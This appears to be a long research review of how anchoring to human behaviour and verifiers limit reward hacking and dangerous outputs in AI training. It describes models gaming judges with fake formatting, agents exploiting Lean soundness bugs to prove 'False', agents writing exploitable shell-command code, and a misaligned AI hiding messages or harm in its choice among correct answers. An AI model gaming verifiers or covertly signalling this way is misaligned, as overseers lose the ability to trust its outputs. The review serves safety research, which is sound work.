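With at least 30 minutes of data, the anchored agents were as successful as the unanchored one and caused far fewer collisions. Their collisions were also milder. Of the collisions the unanchored agent caused, 23.3% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for an anchored agent. The anchored agents also did much better than the imitators that anchored them.

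An anchor based on only ten minutes of driving lowered the success rate, and all the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as without an anchor. They also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 steps (about 6.4 seconds) instead of 38 (about 3.8 seconds). Cornelisse and colleagues count the slower driving as an improvement, since people don't usually drive as fast as they can.

The small loss in performance is unsurprising because driving well rarely requires behavior that is unusual for humans. Most human drivers arrive without hitting anyone, so safe driving is already likely under the human prior, and a better driver mostly does ordinary things with fewer mistakes. Nobody wanted the unusual strategies that the anchor discouraged. Even for driving, the evidence is limited because the other road users could not react to the agent. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored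 agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

This anchor would also be a weak defence against rare catastrophes, because it measures KL divergence from the human model to the agent, the reverse of the usual direction. Suppose the human model gives some manoeuvre a probability of one in a billion, and the agent does it 10% of the time and scales down the probabilities of all other actions proportionally. The divergence is about 1.7 nats in the usual direction. In the driving study's direction it is about 0.1 nats, and would stay there even if the human model gave the manoeuvre a probability a trillion times smaller. The penalty mainly stops an agent from neglecting common human behaviour, which helps it fit in with traffic, but it does little to rule out manoeuvres that people almost never make.

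### Why language-model developers drop the penalty

Language models are closer to the original argument, since people hope to get new proofs and treatments from them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and a program checks the answers, for example by comparing them with known solutions. The standard objective is

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how much reward the model has to gain to justify each nat of divergence. At zero there is no anchor in the objective, though the model still starts from its original weights.

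Setting β to zero has become common. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the penalty in its objective but then sets β to zero, following other recent work. *iGRPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of the widely used training method GRPO, compares several values of β and finds that the penalty brings only marginal gains, so it recommends zero as the simpler option. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

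Ackermann and colleagues also measured how much the penalty lowers accuracy. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with either a fixed rule or another small language model judging the answers. The table shows how often the trained models were actually right. Its last row is for gradient regularization, which has no anchor and instead steers training away from solutions where a slight change to the model's weights would sharply change the reward.

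| Training method | Fixed rule, 0.5B model | Fixed rule, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the AI judge, the larger model ended up far worse than before training when the penalty was left out. Models trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. These results support the main reply to the argument against anchoring, that a developer with a reliable verifier can safely loosen the anchor. They also show that loosening it can make a model much worse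 when the verifier is poor.

The penalty probably caused the eight-point loss by making learning slower or less effective within the time available, rather than by making correct answers unreachable, which is what the argument predicts. With β at 0.05, the value used here, a perfectly trained model would multiply the odds of an answer by e^20, or nearly 500 million, for each extra point of reward. That is easily enough to raise a 3% success rate to nearly 100% despite the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also did not tune β for this task, and a better value might have reduced the loss.

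Other experiments found that loosening the penalty made results worse. *Where to Look* (2026) tested whether models could explore a scene until they reached a target viewpoint. One model succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it succeeded 15.0% of the time with the penalty weight β at 0.05, and only 9.4% with β at 0.01. It also became worse at judging when to stop. Reinforcement learning itself harmed this model, and the stronger penalty limited the damage.

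*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL penalty got worse during training on tasks where reward was rare and came only at the end. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from a recent snapshot of the same model, so the result shows that a penalty can keep training stable even when there is no human behaviour to stay close to.

### Resetting the reference

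A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current model. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in theory, this amounts to a weaker penalty. With a penalty of strength β, each round of perfect training multiplies the probability of an output with reward r by e^(r/β), before normalization. After k rounds the total factor is e^(kr/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore give the same result as one round at 0.06.

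Suppose a treatment has a prior probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0, and β is 1. The first round raises the treatment's probability to only 2.7 in a million, but after 19 rounds it is over 99%. Each round moves the model at most about 0.13 nats from its predecessor, yet the final model is about 13.7 nats from the original. Dangerous outputs that scored higher than the treatment would come to dominate, as they do under a weak fixed penalty. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that if every output starts with a nonzero probability and the rounds continue indefinitely, the average reward approaches the highest possible. A moving anchor therefore sets no final limit on either capability or danger.

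Real training would be hard to start on this example, because the one-in-a-million treatment could not be rewarded until the model produced it. Ackermann and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt, and at that rate the treatment would appear about once in 125,000 prompts.

In their experiments, resets did better than the theory predicts. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, then scored the summaries with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the true reward. Runs at 0.3 with resets and at 0.06 without them reached similar scores on the training reward, as expected, but the gold scores were much higher with resets. The share of summaries that beat a human-written one was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% without them for one model, and 70.2% and 54.1% for another. In a third case, resets made no real difference.

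Lowering β to match the schedule of resets also helped, but not as much. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets moves the model to a region where small changes to its weights matter less and the reward model is more accurate. The next round starts there, and the penalty keeps the model nearby.

This makes it harder to tell from the value of β how much true reward an anchor gives up. Two training runs with the same theoretical endpoint can differ greatly in true reward, because real training does not reach that endpoint. In a separate test on following general instructions, however, resets were slightly better than a fixed penalty for one size of model and worse for the other two. The experiments also concern summaries and instructions that people handle easily, so they do not show that resets lead safely to superhuman results.

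### What the penalty limits and what it misses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out how much a fixed reference protects against reward hacking, which here means giving wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The proof follows a model that starts at the reference and is trained so that the penalised objective never falls. This objective is the probability of passing the verifier minus β times K, the model's KL divergence from the reference. The penalty βK therefore can't exceed the gain in the pass probability. If that probability starts at p, it can rise by at most 1 − p, so K never exceeds (1 − p)/β. The probability of a hack then differs from the reference's by at most √(K/2).

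The bound guarantees nothing at ordinary penalty strengths. If the model starts with a pass rate of 30% and β is 0.05, K could be as high as 14 nats, but the formula is informative only when K is below 2. Guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points with this formula would require a β of 35, 700 times stronger. At that strength, even perfect training would raise the pass rate only from 30% to 30.6%. Real training may change the model far less than the bound allows, but developers can get the guarantee only by giving up nearly all the improvement.

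Another limit is that the penalty does not depend on which accepted answers are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B, but only one is right. The rewards and the penalty are the same whichever one it is, so training proceeds identically. An update that makes B less likely without making A less likely reduces hacks, or accepted wrong answers, if A is right, but it reduces correct answers if B is right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only the verifier's feedback and the training record can guarantee in both cases that it will reduce hacks without losing correct answers.

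The same limit applies to gradient regularization, despite its good results on GSM8K. If a verifier accepted every answer, the reward would be flat everywhere, so the method would correct nothing, however many answers were wrong. Success on particular tasks is still possible because wrong answers may happen to be unusual or depend on fragile tricks, but guaranteeing it requires some other source of information about which answers are correct.

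Training can also go wrong faster than the formula for perfect training predicts. In one experiment, the researchers first trained a small language model on an equal mix of correct answers and hacks. The verifier rewarded both equally, so the exact optimum of the penalised objective would have kept their shares equal among accepted answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

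### Superhuman results by approved stages

One reply to the argument against anchoring is that a system could reach superhuman results in stages, each of which people approve. In an online discussion, a defender of this idea described how it would work in chess. The AI looks for short sequences of moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach alone. It chooses among them as a quantilizer would, and repeats this throughout the game. It should play much better than the user, though worse than an engine with no such limit. The defender thought this might be good enough.

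The chess programs of Jacob and colleagues offer some support for the idea that human-like steps can add up to a superhuman result. A program that chose among human-like moves at every turn won most of its games against one that only imitated human players. Research may often allow the same approach. A long proof can consist of lemmas that a mathematician would recognise as progress, even if no mathematician would have found them all.

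A critic in the discussion pointed out that chess engines win partly through moves that people think are bad. A user who has to approve each stage would reject those moves, so this method still gives up some superhuman results. How many depends on how often good solutions pass through stages that look bad. For instance, a drug programme might have to pursue a molecule that most chemists would abandon.

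The critic's other objection was about safety. Engines see much more than people do, so when both rate a move highly, people may often do so for the wrong reasons. In chess this only leads to pleasant surprises. But the critic imagined a powerful AI that wanted to turn off the stars until the universe was colder. If people forbade anything frightening, the AI would look for a way to turn off the stars without frightening anyone.

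The defender replied that a quantilizer is unlikely to turn off the stars if the user would almost never decide to. The defender added that the AI in this scheme has no long-term plan of its own and at each stage tries only to reach a position that the user rates highly. The critic accepted this but noted that the scheme relies heavily on the user's ratings.

The reply removes the hidden long-term goal, but the user can still approve of bad positions by mistake. Suppose the user badly overrates 1% of the positions within reach, and the AI picks from the 1% that the user rates highest. Every position it picks could be one that the user overrates. Repeating the process gives these mistakes more chances to accumulate. A quantilizer's caps also multiply from one stage to the next, so the original human model soon provides little protection.

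The defender also suggested that users could approve some moves without understanding them. Someone who knows that an exhaustive search produced a chess move has good reason to trust it, even if it looks terrible. This would recover the moves the critic expected anchoring to give up, but the user would be relying on the search to verify the move, and its resemblance to human play would no longer matter.

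## How accurate a verifier must be

The strongest reply to the argument against anchoring is that a developer can check what an output does rather than how human it looks. The developer drops the strict anchor, samples or trains as far into the tail as the task requires, and uses a verifier to select which outputs to release. An anchor cannot separate a treatment from a pathogen disguised as one if the two are equally rare, but a good enough verifier can. The number of bad outputs the model produces doesn't matter as long as the verifier stops them all.

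This would not give up any superhuman results, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible text, including any treatment someone could write down. But solutions are rare, and the verifier's mistakes must be much rarer still.

### The filtered prior

A developer who keeps drawing from the human prior until the verifier accepts something is sampling from the filtered prior. If the accepted outputs have a total prior probability of s, each becomes 1/s times as probable.

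Dymetman's result that no other distribution of accepted outputs is closer to the original follows from one line of algebra. Take any distribution q that produces only accepted outputs. On those outputs, the filtered prior's probabilities are all exactly 1/s times the original ones, so

KL(q‖human prior) = KL(q‖filtered prior) + ln(1/s).

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is zero when q is the filtered prior and positive otherwise, so the filtered prior has the smallest total.

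In Dymetman's example with five possible outputs, the prior probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the verifier accepts the first three. The accepted outputs have a total probability of 0.5, so filtering doubles their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The filtered distribution is 0.69 nats from the original. A model that always gave the first output would also pass every time, but it would be 2.3 nats from the original. Training that rewards only passing would reward both equally.

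The filtered prior therefore keeps part of anchoring's appeal, since the more human-like of the accepted outputs remain more probable. Training never quite reaches the filtered prior, because a language model always leaves some probability on rejected outputs. This also makes the model's KL divergence from the filtered prior infinite. Dymetman points out that the filtered prior's KL divergence from the model is finite, so developers could minimise that instead.

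The theorem counts any output the verifier accepts as valid. If the verifier accepts some wrong outputs, the filtered prior keeps them and the correct solutions in their original proportions, and wrong outputs are far more common than correct ones to begin with.

### What Bayes' rule requires

Let p be the prior mass of correct solutions, t the verifier's true-positive rate (the share of correct outputs it accepts) and f its false-positive rate. The verifier then accepts a correct output on a fraction tp of all draws and a wrong one on a fraction f(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

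tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The table shows this share when p is one in a million and the verifier never rejects a correct solution.

| False-positive rate f | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | Wrong outputs accepted per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^-4 | about 1% | 100 |
| 10^-6 | one half | 1 |
| 10^-8 | 99% | 0.01 |

A verifier that catches 99% of errors would work well for a model that is right half the time, since 99% of accepted outputs would be correct. For the one-in-a-million treatment, the same verifier would accept about 10,000 useless molecules for every one that works. The false-positive rate has to be below p before most accepted outputs are correct, and about a hundred times below p before 99% of them are. The true-positive rate matters far less. If the verifier wrongly rejected half of all working treatments, the 99% in the last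 row would only fall to 98%, and the developer would need twice as many samples.

The verifier multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f. Making the treatment certain took a KL budget of 13.8 nats. When f is one in a million, ln(t/f) is also 13.8, but this only brings the odds to even. Raising the probability that the output is correct to 99% requires ln(t/f) to be 18.4. A developer can loosen the anchor by that much only if the verifier supplies at least as much information about which outputs are good.

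These figures concern usefulness more than safety, because most of the wrong outputs would be duds. Suppose dangerous outputs are as common as treatments and the verifier catches 99% of them. It then accepts one dangerous output for every hundred treatments, however many duds it lets through. A verifier can therefore improve on the ratio u/d, which an anchor alone cannot do. But the argument against anchoring is about dangerous outputs that look as good as the solutions, and a verifier might catch far fewer than 99% of those.

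The requirement also becomes stricter as research succeeds. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study an AI system that generates candidates, stores the ones its verifier accepts and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easier discoveries, its probability of producing a new one falls, and the tolerable false-positive rate falls in proportion. To keep errors to 10% of what the system newly accepts, the false-positive rate f can be at most about a ninth of that probability. If one candidate in a million is a new discovery, the limit is about one in nine million, and if one in 100 million is, the limit is about one in 900 million. A verifier that worked well at first can therefore start to accept mostly errors, even though it has not changed. Retraining makes this worse, because the system becomes more likely to repeat the errors it has stored.

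### Reaching rare solutions

Even with a perfect verifier, finding the solution takes 1/p draws on average, which is a million for the treatment. A 95% chance of success takes about three million. At an assumed ten cents a draw, the average search would cost $100,000, which is cheap for a cure. If the prior mass were one in a trillion, the average search would cost $100 billion.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who has many problems and a limited number of attempts. On many benchmarks, the share of unsolved problems shrinks very slowly as the number of attempts grows. If that trend continued forever, the average number of attempts needed per problem would be infinite, so a developer who finished each problem before starting the next would eventually get stuck. They prove that giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn solves more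 problems with the same number of attempts, even with an imperfect verifier, as long as its two error rates add up to less than 1. However, this method leaves the hardest problems until last, and those have the smallest p and so the largest share of false positives.

Training can instead raise p, the treatment's probability. If p rose from one in a million to 10%, about 92% of the outputs accepted by a verifier with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. Rewarding whatever that same verifier accepts can't achieve this, because treatments and false positives earn the same reward, so their odds relative to each other don't change. A model trained perfectly on this reward would pass the verifier every time, but only one output in 10,000 would work. Raising p to 10% requires another source of improvement, such as practice on easier problems that a verifier can check reliably, or partial credit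 for intermediate steps.

Removing the anchor can also prevent some discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that if retraining keeps favouring results the system has already stored, the probability of an undiscovered one can shrink exponentially, and the system may never find it. A penalty for diverging from a fixed base distribution prevents this by keeping every output's probability within a constant factor of its original value.

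That factor limits both increases and decreases in probability. If it is 10, the treatment's probability must stay between one in ten million and one in 100,000. Making the treatment nearly certain requires a factor of about a million, which also allows other undiscovered results to become a million times rarer.

### When the verifier gives a score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how accurate the score has to be. The answer depends on coverage, which compares the base model, π_ref, with a better policy that the developer would like to match, π*:

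C = the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over outputs y drawn from π*.

If π* is the filtered prior of a perfect verifier, every output it produces is 1/p times as probable as under the base model. The coverage C is then 1/p, which is a million for the treatment. A high C means the base model rarely produces what the developer wants.

Their lower bound applies to any method of choosing among the base model's outputs. When C is at least 16, there are cases in which the method's average reward falls short of π*'s by at least

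¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the score's mean squared error over the base model's outputs.

With C at a million, this shortfall is 250ε. If a working treatment is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, keeping the shortfall to 0.1 requires ε ≤ 0.0004, or ε² ≤ 1.6 × 10^-7. Each mistake by a pass-or-fail verifier has a squared error of 1, so this allows about one mistake in six million outputs. Bayes' rule gives a similar figure, since 90% of accepted outputs are correct when the false-positive rate is about one in nine million. The bound describes the worst case, and a particular task may tolerate more error, but a developer would need to know that in advance to rely on it.

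Drawing more samples can also make the result of best-of-n worse, because it raises the chance that some wrong output has a badly inflated score. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a wrong answer that scores above every correct one. The chance that best-of-n chooses such an answer is 1% with 100 samples, 56% with 8,192, and almost 100% with 100,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the possible loss from such errors grows with the square root of n.

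They propose a more pessimistic method, which multiplies each output's base probability by (r − λ)/β, where r is the score, or by zero if the score is below λ. The developer sets β to control how cautious the method is, and the method picks λ so that the probabilities sum to 1. To sample from the resulting distribution, the method draws outputs from the base model and keeps each with probability proportional to its multiplier.

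If scores run from 0 to 1, no output's probability can be multiplied by more than 1 + 1/β, however many samples the developer draws. Like the quantilizer's cap, this limit keeps an overrated output from dominating. With β at 0.05, the limit is 21 times the original probability, which is far stricter than a KL penalty with the same β.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, the school-level maths problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows how each method changed accuracy relative to a single answer, with up to 8,192 draws and the best β for each reward model.

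| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method kept the weakest reward model from making results worse, although its 0.9% gain is within the margin of error. It did not help with the two largest reward models. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because each answer is either right or wrong. The ideal policy then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same amount, and best-of-n is already nearly optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference when the score also depends on the quality of the reasoning.

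Pessimism does not solve the problem of extreme rarity. The treatment becomes nearly certain only if β is about one in a million, and at that value the cap lets an equally rare output with the same score become just as probable.

### Ceilings on real tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed early on how false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve. They had language models write short programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the original unit tests as the verifier. They then ran the passing programs through a much larger set of tests to find which were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

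Resampling until a program passes the verifier cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. For some weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited sampling would not have matched it. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. Models solve easy problems within a few tries, so the problems that take many tries are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The models are now old, but the ceiling follows from Bayes' rule and applies to newer ones too.

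Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. If one attempt in six passes and half of those are wrong, the false-positive rate is about 9%. At that rate, if only one output in a million were correct, about one in 90,000 accepted outputs would be correct.

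Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a system that draws N outputs and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. Its probability of submitting a correct one is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is tp, the probability that a draw is correct and passes, and s is tp + f(1 − p), the probability that it passes at all. The first factor is the share given by Bayes' rule, and the second is the chance that at least one draw passes. For the treatment, with f at 1%, the system gets within 1% of its ceiling after about 500 draws, but that ceiling is only 1 in 10,000. It nearly always has something to submit long before a working treatment is likely to appear.

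Iyengar tested the formula with public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering. The data covered 26 models, 175 software agents and six kinds of verifier, and Iyengar reran 80,403 programs as part of the work. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced the right answer at least once for 98% of the problems when it had enough attempts. Its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

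Majority voting is a particularly bad way to look for superhuman results. It selects the answer the model gives most often, so it acts as another anchor and will reject a solution that appears only once in a million attempts.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Developers can combine several weak verifiers. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if the verifiers' errors are independent and an output has to pass every verifier, their effects on the odds that it is good multiply. Take a million candidate molecules, one of which works, and a series of assays that each pass 1% of useless molecules by mistake. The first assay leaves about 10,000 useless molecules, the second about 100 and the third about one. A molecule that also passes a fourth has about a 99% chance of being the one that works. The number of assays needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a one-in-a-trillion treatment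 would need seven.

All of this assumes that errors in different assays are independent. If one useless molecule in 1,000 interferes with every assay in the same way, about a thousand useless molecules will pass any number of assays. Repeating an experiment removes random errors, but removing these shared errors takes a different kind of experiment.

Language models that act as judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, another set of maths problems, and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase for wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong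 answers by a quarter and improved final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The benefit of extra judges therefore has to be measured for each task.

On MATH-500, one judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.8. If errors were independent, 31 judges of that quality would have to accept an answer unanimously to raise its chance of being correct from one in a million to 99%. But many wrong answers get past nearly all the judges, so adding more of the same kind is unlikely to bring the certainty close to 99%.

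An AI judge can also make another verifier's false-positive rate look much lower than it is. In the hardest group of problems in Rao and colleagues' study, human experts rejected 49% of the solutions the verifier had accepted, while one language model rejected 24% and another 13%.

### Stronger models and fixed tests

A verifier's false-positive rate also depends on which model produced the outputs. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, ranking by false-positive rate gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy. A likely reason is that a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right, so simple tests miss the remaining bug. Stronger models may also fail mostly on problems with poor tests.

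This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is safer to use on these problems because it is usually right, even though a larger share of its wrong programs pass the tests.

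On a problem it almost never solves, the strong model loses that advantage, and its mistakes remain hard to catch. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary problems or weaker models could therefore be far lower than the rate on superhuman work.

Adjusting a reward model's pass mark can partly correct a tendency to accept more wrong answers from larger models. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's. When Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that each model's correct answers passed equally often, only nine did. But the adjustment requires answers already known to be correct, which nobody has for problems that people cannot solve, and it cannot be applied to a fixed test suite, which has no pass mark.

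### Proof checkers

Measuring a very low false-positive rate is impractical. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 100 million, a developer would have to watch the verifier reject about 300 million wrong outputs without a mistake, and would need another way to know they were wrong. Confidence at this level has to come from how the verifier works. A test suite usually checks only a few of the possible inputs, so it cannot provide that confidence. Even with the 1.5% false-positive rate for Vicuna-7B, only about one accepted program in 15,000 would be a correct one-in-a-million solution, and model judges are much worse than test suites.

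Proof checkers come much closer, because they check every step. Stroebl and colleagues treated them as having no false positives. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a core program called the kernel checks proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in mathematics, explains that people can trust a proof checked by Lean as long as the kernel is correct. Some bugs, which developers call soundness bugs, allow a proof of the statement "False", from which any other statement follows.

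Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and the bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could be exploited even with comparator. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs that OpenAI had found by testing Lean with AI. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two different proofs of "False".

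Bugs outside the kernel can also let bad proofs through. The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), used a bug in how Lean splits strings of text to make it display a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving AI system, had passed only because of another bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. The paper advises developers to use patched versions, check which axioms each proof relies on, and apply the strictest checks when they use Lean to give rewards in training.

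A patched checker probably catches nearly all of the ordinary mistakes in a model's proofs. Exploits are the greater concern, because a proof of "False" works for every theorem, so it doesn't become rarer as theorems get harder. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in a billion attempts. If it produces a real proof once in a thousand attempts, only about one accepted proof in a million is an exploit. If it produces a real proof once in a trillion attempts, 99.9% of accepted proofs are exploits. Developers can fix the bug behind each exploit, and a person who reads the proof may well notice the exploit, but better models will also be better at finding new ones.

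Lean also cannot ensure that a formal statement means what people intended. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalise the mathematics of machine learning, reports three false target statements that had survived several rounds of AI review. An AI agent kept failing to prove them, and a person found the errors by constructing counterexamples. If people settle the statement before the search begins, they have to review it only once, however many candidate proofs the model produces. If the model can change the statement as it searches, it can also pass by proving a misleading one.

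## Correct outputs that can still do harm

A verifier can always judge correctly whether an output works and still provide no information about whether that output is safe. Software is a clear example, because researchers can test a program's function and its security separately.

### Working code with a weakness

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed one file from a Java application and had six AI coding agents recreate it from a specification. The file attaches storage to a server by running the system's "mount" command on stored paths. The specification gave the command but not how the program should launch it.

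Four agents passed the parts of the command to the operating system as a list, so text in a path could not run as a command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 instead joined the parts into one line of text and passed it to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so anyone who can store a path can add a semicolon and their own command, and the server will run it. All six programs passed the same 12 functional tests.

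Let g be the prior mass of correct programs without the weakness and h the prior mass of correct programs with it. Even a verifier that never misjudges correctness accepts both kinds, so the ratio of harmful to harmless programs among accepted outputs stays at h/g. Drawing more samples or adding more tests of whether the mount command works doesn't change this ratio.

The full benchmark has 450 tasks, all based on real vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of them, but 297 of those programs contained the vulnerability. A verifier that checked correctness perfectly would have rejected the 40 failures and still accepted all 297 vulnerable programs.

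Most code is probably not this bad, because Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested a Claude coding agent on 48 other tasks. Of the agent's programs, 94.2% worked and 86.7% both worked and were secure, so about 8% of the working programs were insecure.

Changing the ratio requires some information about security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a program that was both working and secure on 46.2% of tasks, up from 24.7%. An anchor to human behaviour would have helped little here, because human programmers wrote much of the vulnerable code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

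### Exploitable search

These agents didn't need a motive to write insecure code. An AI system with aims of its own could do worse than h/g, because it could choose a harmful program every time and still pass every test. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving named this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025), a post connected with the UK AI Security Institute. The problem arises whenever a task has many correct answers and a misaligned system can choose among them without lowering its score.

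One of Pfau and Irving's examples is an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI consistently fails to mention problems that the researchers have overlooked. Pfau and Irving are mainly concerned with settings where no single failure is catastrophic. The danger there comes from many small choices that serve the same hidden purpose, especially if early choices make later ones easier.

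The choice among correct answers can also carry a message. If a task has 1,024 equally good answers, choosing one conveys ten bits. A hundred such tasks convey 1,000 bits, which is enough for a short paragraph of instructions to another AI system.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment on a related effect. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any list that contains anything else, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal to test whether it has picked up the preference. The filter checks the format perfectly but cannot detect whether the numbers carry the teacher's preference. The paper attributes this transfer to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses relatively little compute, so it may not occur with other kinds of training.

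Pfau and Irving's proposed remedy is to make the system choose among correct answers at random. They would train it in a game between two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob privately picks a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule does not label the output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce another output that scores about as well and is not evil under the rule.

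If Alice favours one kind of answer, Bob can win by picking a rule against it. So with unlimited computing power and a pass-or-fail score, Alice's best strategy is to choose uniformly among correct answers. Pfau and Irving then assume that every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well. This would be true if every bad output were a good one with a subtle, removable flaw, as with the mount command. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

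This requires a separate good output for each bad one. If ten flawed programs are all near the same clean one, choosing uniformly among the eleven gives a flawed program with probability 10/11.

Rewarding randomness directly would be simpler, but a model can become more random by varying the variable names in its code without becoming safer. Another idea is to pick a random mathematical condition and accept only answers that satisfy it. This is impractical for long programs, which may have thousands of bits of free choice, because finding an answer that meets such a strict condition takes too long.

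The game might do better if Bob's rules were short prompts. An output would count as evil if a language model gave it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from such renaming. However, every important kind of harm would need a short description. Alice and Bob might also share a hidden aim and cooperate. Pfau and Irving had no experimental results, but suggested training a model to write vulnerable code and then checking whether the game brought its rate of vulnerabilities back to normal.

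### From one half to nearly zero

In the replies to *Unexploitable search*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a game of this kind would not push harm towards zero. If some rules detect harmful outputs, Bob can also reverse them to label harmless outputs evil. An Alice who was always nice would then lose, so training could push a harmless system towards doing harm about half the time. A rate of one half would be better than the rate among Claude Fable 5's working programs in the benchmark, but far worse than the 8% in the smaller test.

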